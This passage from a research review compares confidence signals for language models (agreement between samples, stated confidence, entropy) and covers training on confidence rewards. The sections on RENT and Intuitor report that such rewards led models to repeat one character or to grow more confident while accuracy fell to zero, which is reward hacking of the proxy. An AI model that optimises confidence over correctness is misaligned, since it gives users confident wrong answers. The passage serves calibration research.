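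Agreement worked slightly better with reasoning off. Across the four question sets other than MATH-500, its AUROC for the 8B model was 0.869 with reasoning off and 0.805 with it on. For the 32B model, it was 0.893 with reasoning off and 0.830 with it on. Looking at each question set individually, agreement worked better with reasoning off on only three of the five.

Guessing limits these scores on multiple-choice questions, because no signal from the model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. If its accuracy is $a$ and the chance of a lucky guess is $c$, then

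$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c} \qquad\qquad \text{highest possible AUROC} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, and random guessing among four options would get 25%. That makes $K$ about 0.18 and the limit on AUROC 0.735, so the observed AUROC of agreement, 0.605, is not as poor as it looks.

When Althoubi tested a combination of the six signals on other question sets, it did not improve on agreement alone. A combination fitted to one model family usually ranked another family's answers well, but it could be poorly calibrated. The combination fitted on Gemma 3 had an ECE of 0.343 when applied to Olmo 3, compared with 0.097 for the one fitted on Olmo 3 itself.

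### Stated confidence and agreement in reasoning models

Measuring agreement requires several samples, which takes a lot of compute when each one contains thousands of tokens. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, a March 2026 preprint by Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, compares agreement with stated confidence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 17 tasks. With several samples, the stated-confidence score is the average confidence stated in the samples that give the most common answer. The combined score is the average of that score and agreement. The table gives the AUROC.

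| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

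Agreement is at a disadvantage with two samples because it can take only two values: the answers match or they do not. If the samples match on a share $r$ of the questions the model gets right and a share $w$ of those it gets wrong, the AUROC is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{r-w}{2}$$

If the two samples agree on 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, for example, the AUROC is 0.675. Stated confidence can take many values, so it can separate questions on which both samples agree. This helps explain why two samples with the combined score did better than eight with either score alone.

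The averages have some exceptions. With eight samples, agreement had the higher AUROC on AIME (0.90 compared with 0.82) and on law (0.67 compared with 0.59), and was slightly ahead on physics and engineering. The AIME result comes from only 60 problems. The AUROC of stated confidence also depended on the prompt, ranging from 0.68 to 0.74 in mathematics across six ways of obtaining it.

Althoubi reports much higher values for agreement, including 0.92 and 0.94 for the two Qwen3 models on MATH-500 with reasoning on. The two studies are still compatible, because Althoubi used eight samples and the highest values come from open-ended mathematics problems, where a wrong answer can take many forms. On GPQA Diamond with eight samples, Del and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.75, and Althoubi found 0.74 to 0.80 for the four reasoning models.

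Both studies also found weaker agreement scores with longer reasoning. Del and colleagues compared high and low reasoning effort in gpt-oss-20b, using the same total number of tokens for each. Longer chains therefore meant fewer samples, which may explain part of the difference.

The studies differ on whether combining signals helps, but they combined different signals. Althoubi's six signals did not include a confidence number written by the model, so they may have lacked the information that improved the combined score in the other study.

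### Confidence as a training reward

Some researchers have used the proxies as training rewards, which requires no reference answers. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, scores them, and makes those with above-average scores more probable. If the score is confidence, training reinforces the more confident responses whether or not they are correct. According to *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), Agarwal and colleagues were the first to study entropy minimisation in post-training large language models.

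*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls its version RENT. The reward is the negative of a response's average token entropy. The paper reports training six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training with different rewards. The averages in the first two rows are calculated from the published results.

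| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% | 50.2% |
| Correct answer format | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| Match with the majority answer | 93.3% | 82.2% | 52.1% | 17.2% | 34.6% | 55.9% |
| High self-certainty | 92.9% | 78.3% | 52.5% | 20.0% | 33.7% | 55.5% |
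| Low entropy (RENT) | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% | 57.7% |

All three proxies produced larger gains than the format reward or random rewards, but random rewards still produced about a third of RENT's average gain. RENT's lead over the majority reward comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems. Without AIME, the two averages are almost equal.

For every set except GSM8K, the models were trained and tested on the same problems, though they never saw the answers. GSM8K is therefore the clearest test of whether the gains extend to new problems. On GSM8K, RENT did slightly worse than the format reward for three of the six models and better by at most one percentage point for two. Only Mistral 7B did substantially better with RENT, scoring 49.2% compared with 39.3%.

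Prabhudesai and colleagues show that average confidence and accuracy rose together during training. This does not establish that the trained model's confident answers are more likely to be right than its less confident ones, and they report neither ECE nor AUROC for the trained models. Before training, low entropy near the end of a response correlated with accuracy more strongly than low entropy at the start, but low entropy on the tokens of the final answer correlated only weakly with accuracy.

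*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which introduced the self-certainty reward under the name Intuitor, found that an entropy reward can make a model's output useless. After a few updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B repeated the same character whatever the prompt. Repeated text has low entropy because each token is easy to predict, so it gets a high reward. RENT, an entropy reward, did not cause this in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which suggests that the outcome depends on the starting model.

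### When confidence rises and accuracy falls

Self-certainty rewards can fail too if training continues. In the preprint *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor on MATH problems. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while accuracy on separate problems fell from 73.4% to zero. The accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters also fell to zero. At zero accuracy, AUROC is undefined because there are no right answers to rank against the wrong ones.

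In one example from Intuitor training, a response calculated that 284 / 2 = 142, then repeatedly listed and checked the divisors of 284 but left out 142. The average self-certainty of the model's response rose from 93.7 at its best checkpoint to 101.6 at the final one.

Lu and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show how early gains can turn into a collapse. The model has three possible answers, each with a confidence reward $d$ and a starting probability: a hesitant wrong one ($d = 0$, probability 0.80), the right one ($d = 1$, probability 0.19), and a confident wrong one ($d = 2$, probability 0.01). As training proceeds, $\theta$ grows from zero, and each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{d\theta}$.

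| $\theta$ | Hesitant wrong answer | Right answer | Confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

Accuracy rises at first because the model is more confident in the right answer than in the most common wrong one. It then falls because the model is even more confident in a rare wrong answer. The example shows that accuracy can collapse, but it doesn't show that every model has such an answer.

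*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments. It finds that rewards taken from a model's own outputs amplify its existing preferences. This helps while confidence matches correctness, but all the tested methods eventually collapsed, whatever the training settings.

Lu and colleagues tried to delay the collapse by making the reward harder to earn. Their method sorts each response's token scores from most to least certain and compares responses in ten windows of the sorted scores. A response earns a reward only if it wins at least eight windows against at least three quarters of the others. Across 12 question sets, the final Qwen3-1.7B model averaged 45.3%, compared with 39.2% before training and 43.5% for Intuitor's best checkpoint. Accuracy on the training problems still fell from 75.2% to 71.1% late in the run, so these results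 do not rule out an eventual collapse.

### Rewarding calibration instead

A reward can also favour accurate confidence rather than high confidence. One such reward is the negative Brier score of the model's stated confidence. When 70% of the answers are right, a stated confidence of 0.7 earns the highest average reward. Computing this reward requires knowing which answers are right, so it lacks the main advantage of rewarding high confidence, which can be done without that information.

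Results so far are mixed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Four rewards of this type raised the AUROC of the model's stated confidence in the first steps of a task by 0.05 to 0.10, while a reward for format alone did not. Task success stayed about the same. Average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, much closer to the 5.7% success rate per step. Much of the improvement in ECE therefore came from the model learning that it usually fails, but the higher AUROC shows that it also got better at telling successes from failures.

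In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a similar reward had almost no effect on Qwen3-14B. Over 437 training steps on trivia questions, the model's stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers made only limited attempts to tune the training. Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.031.
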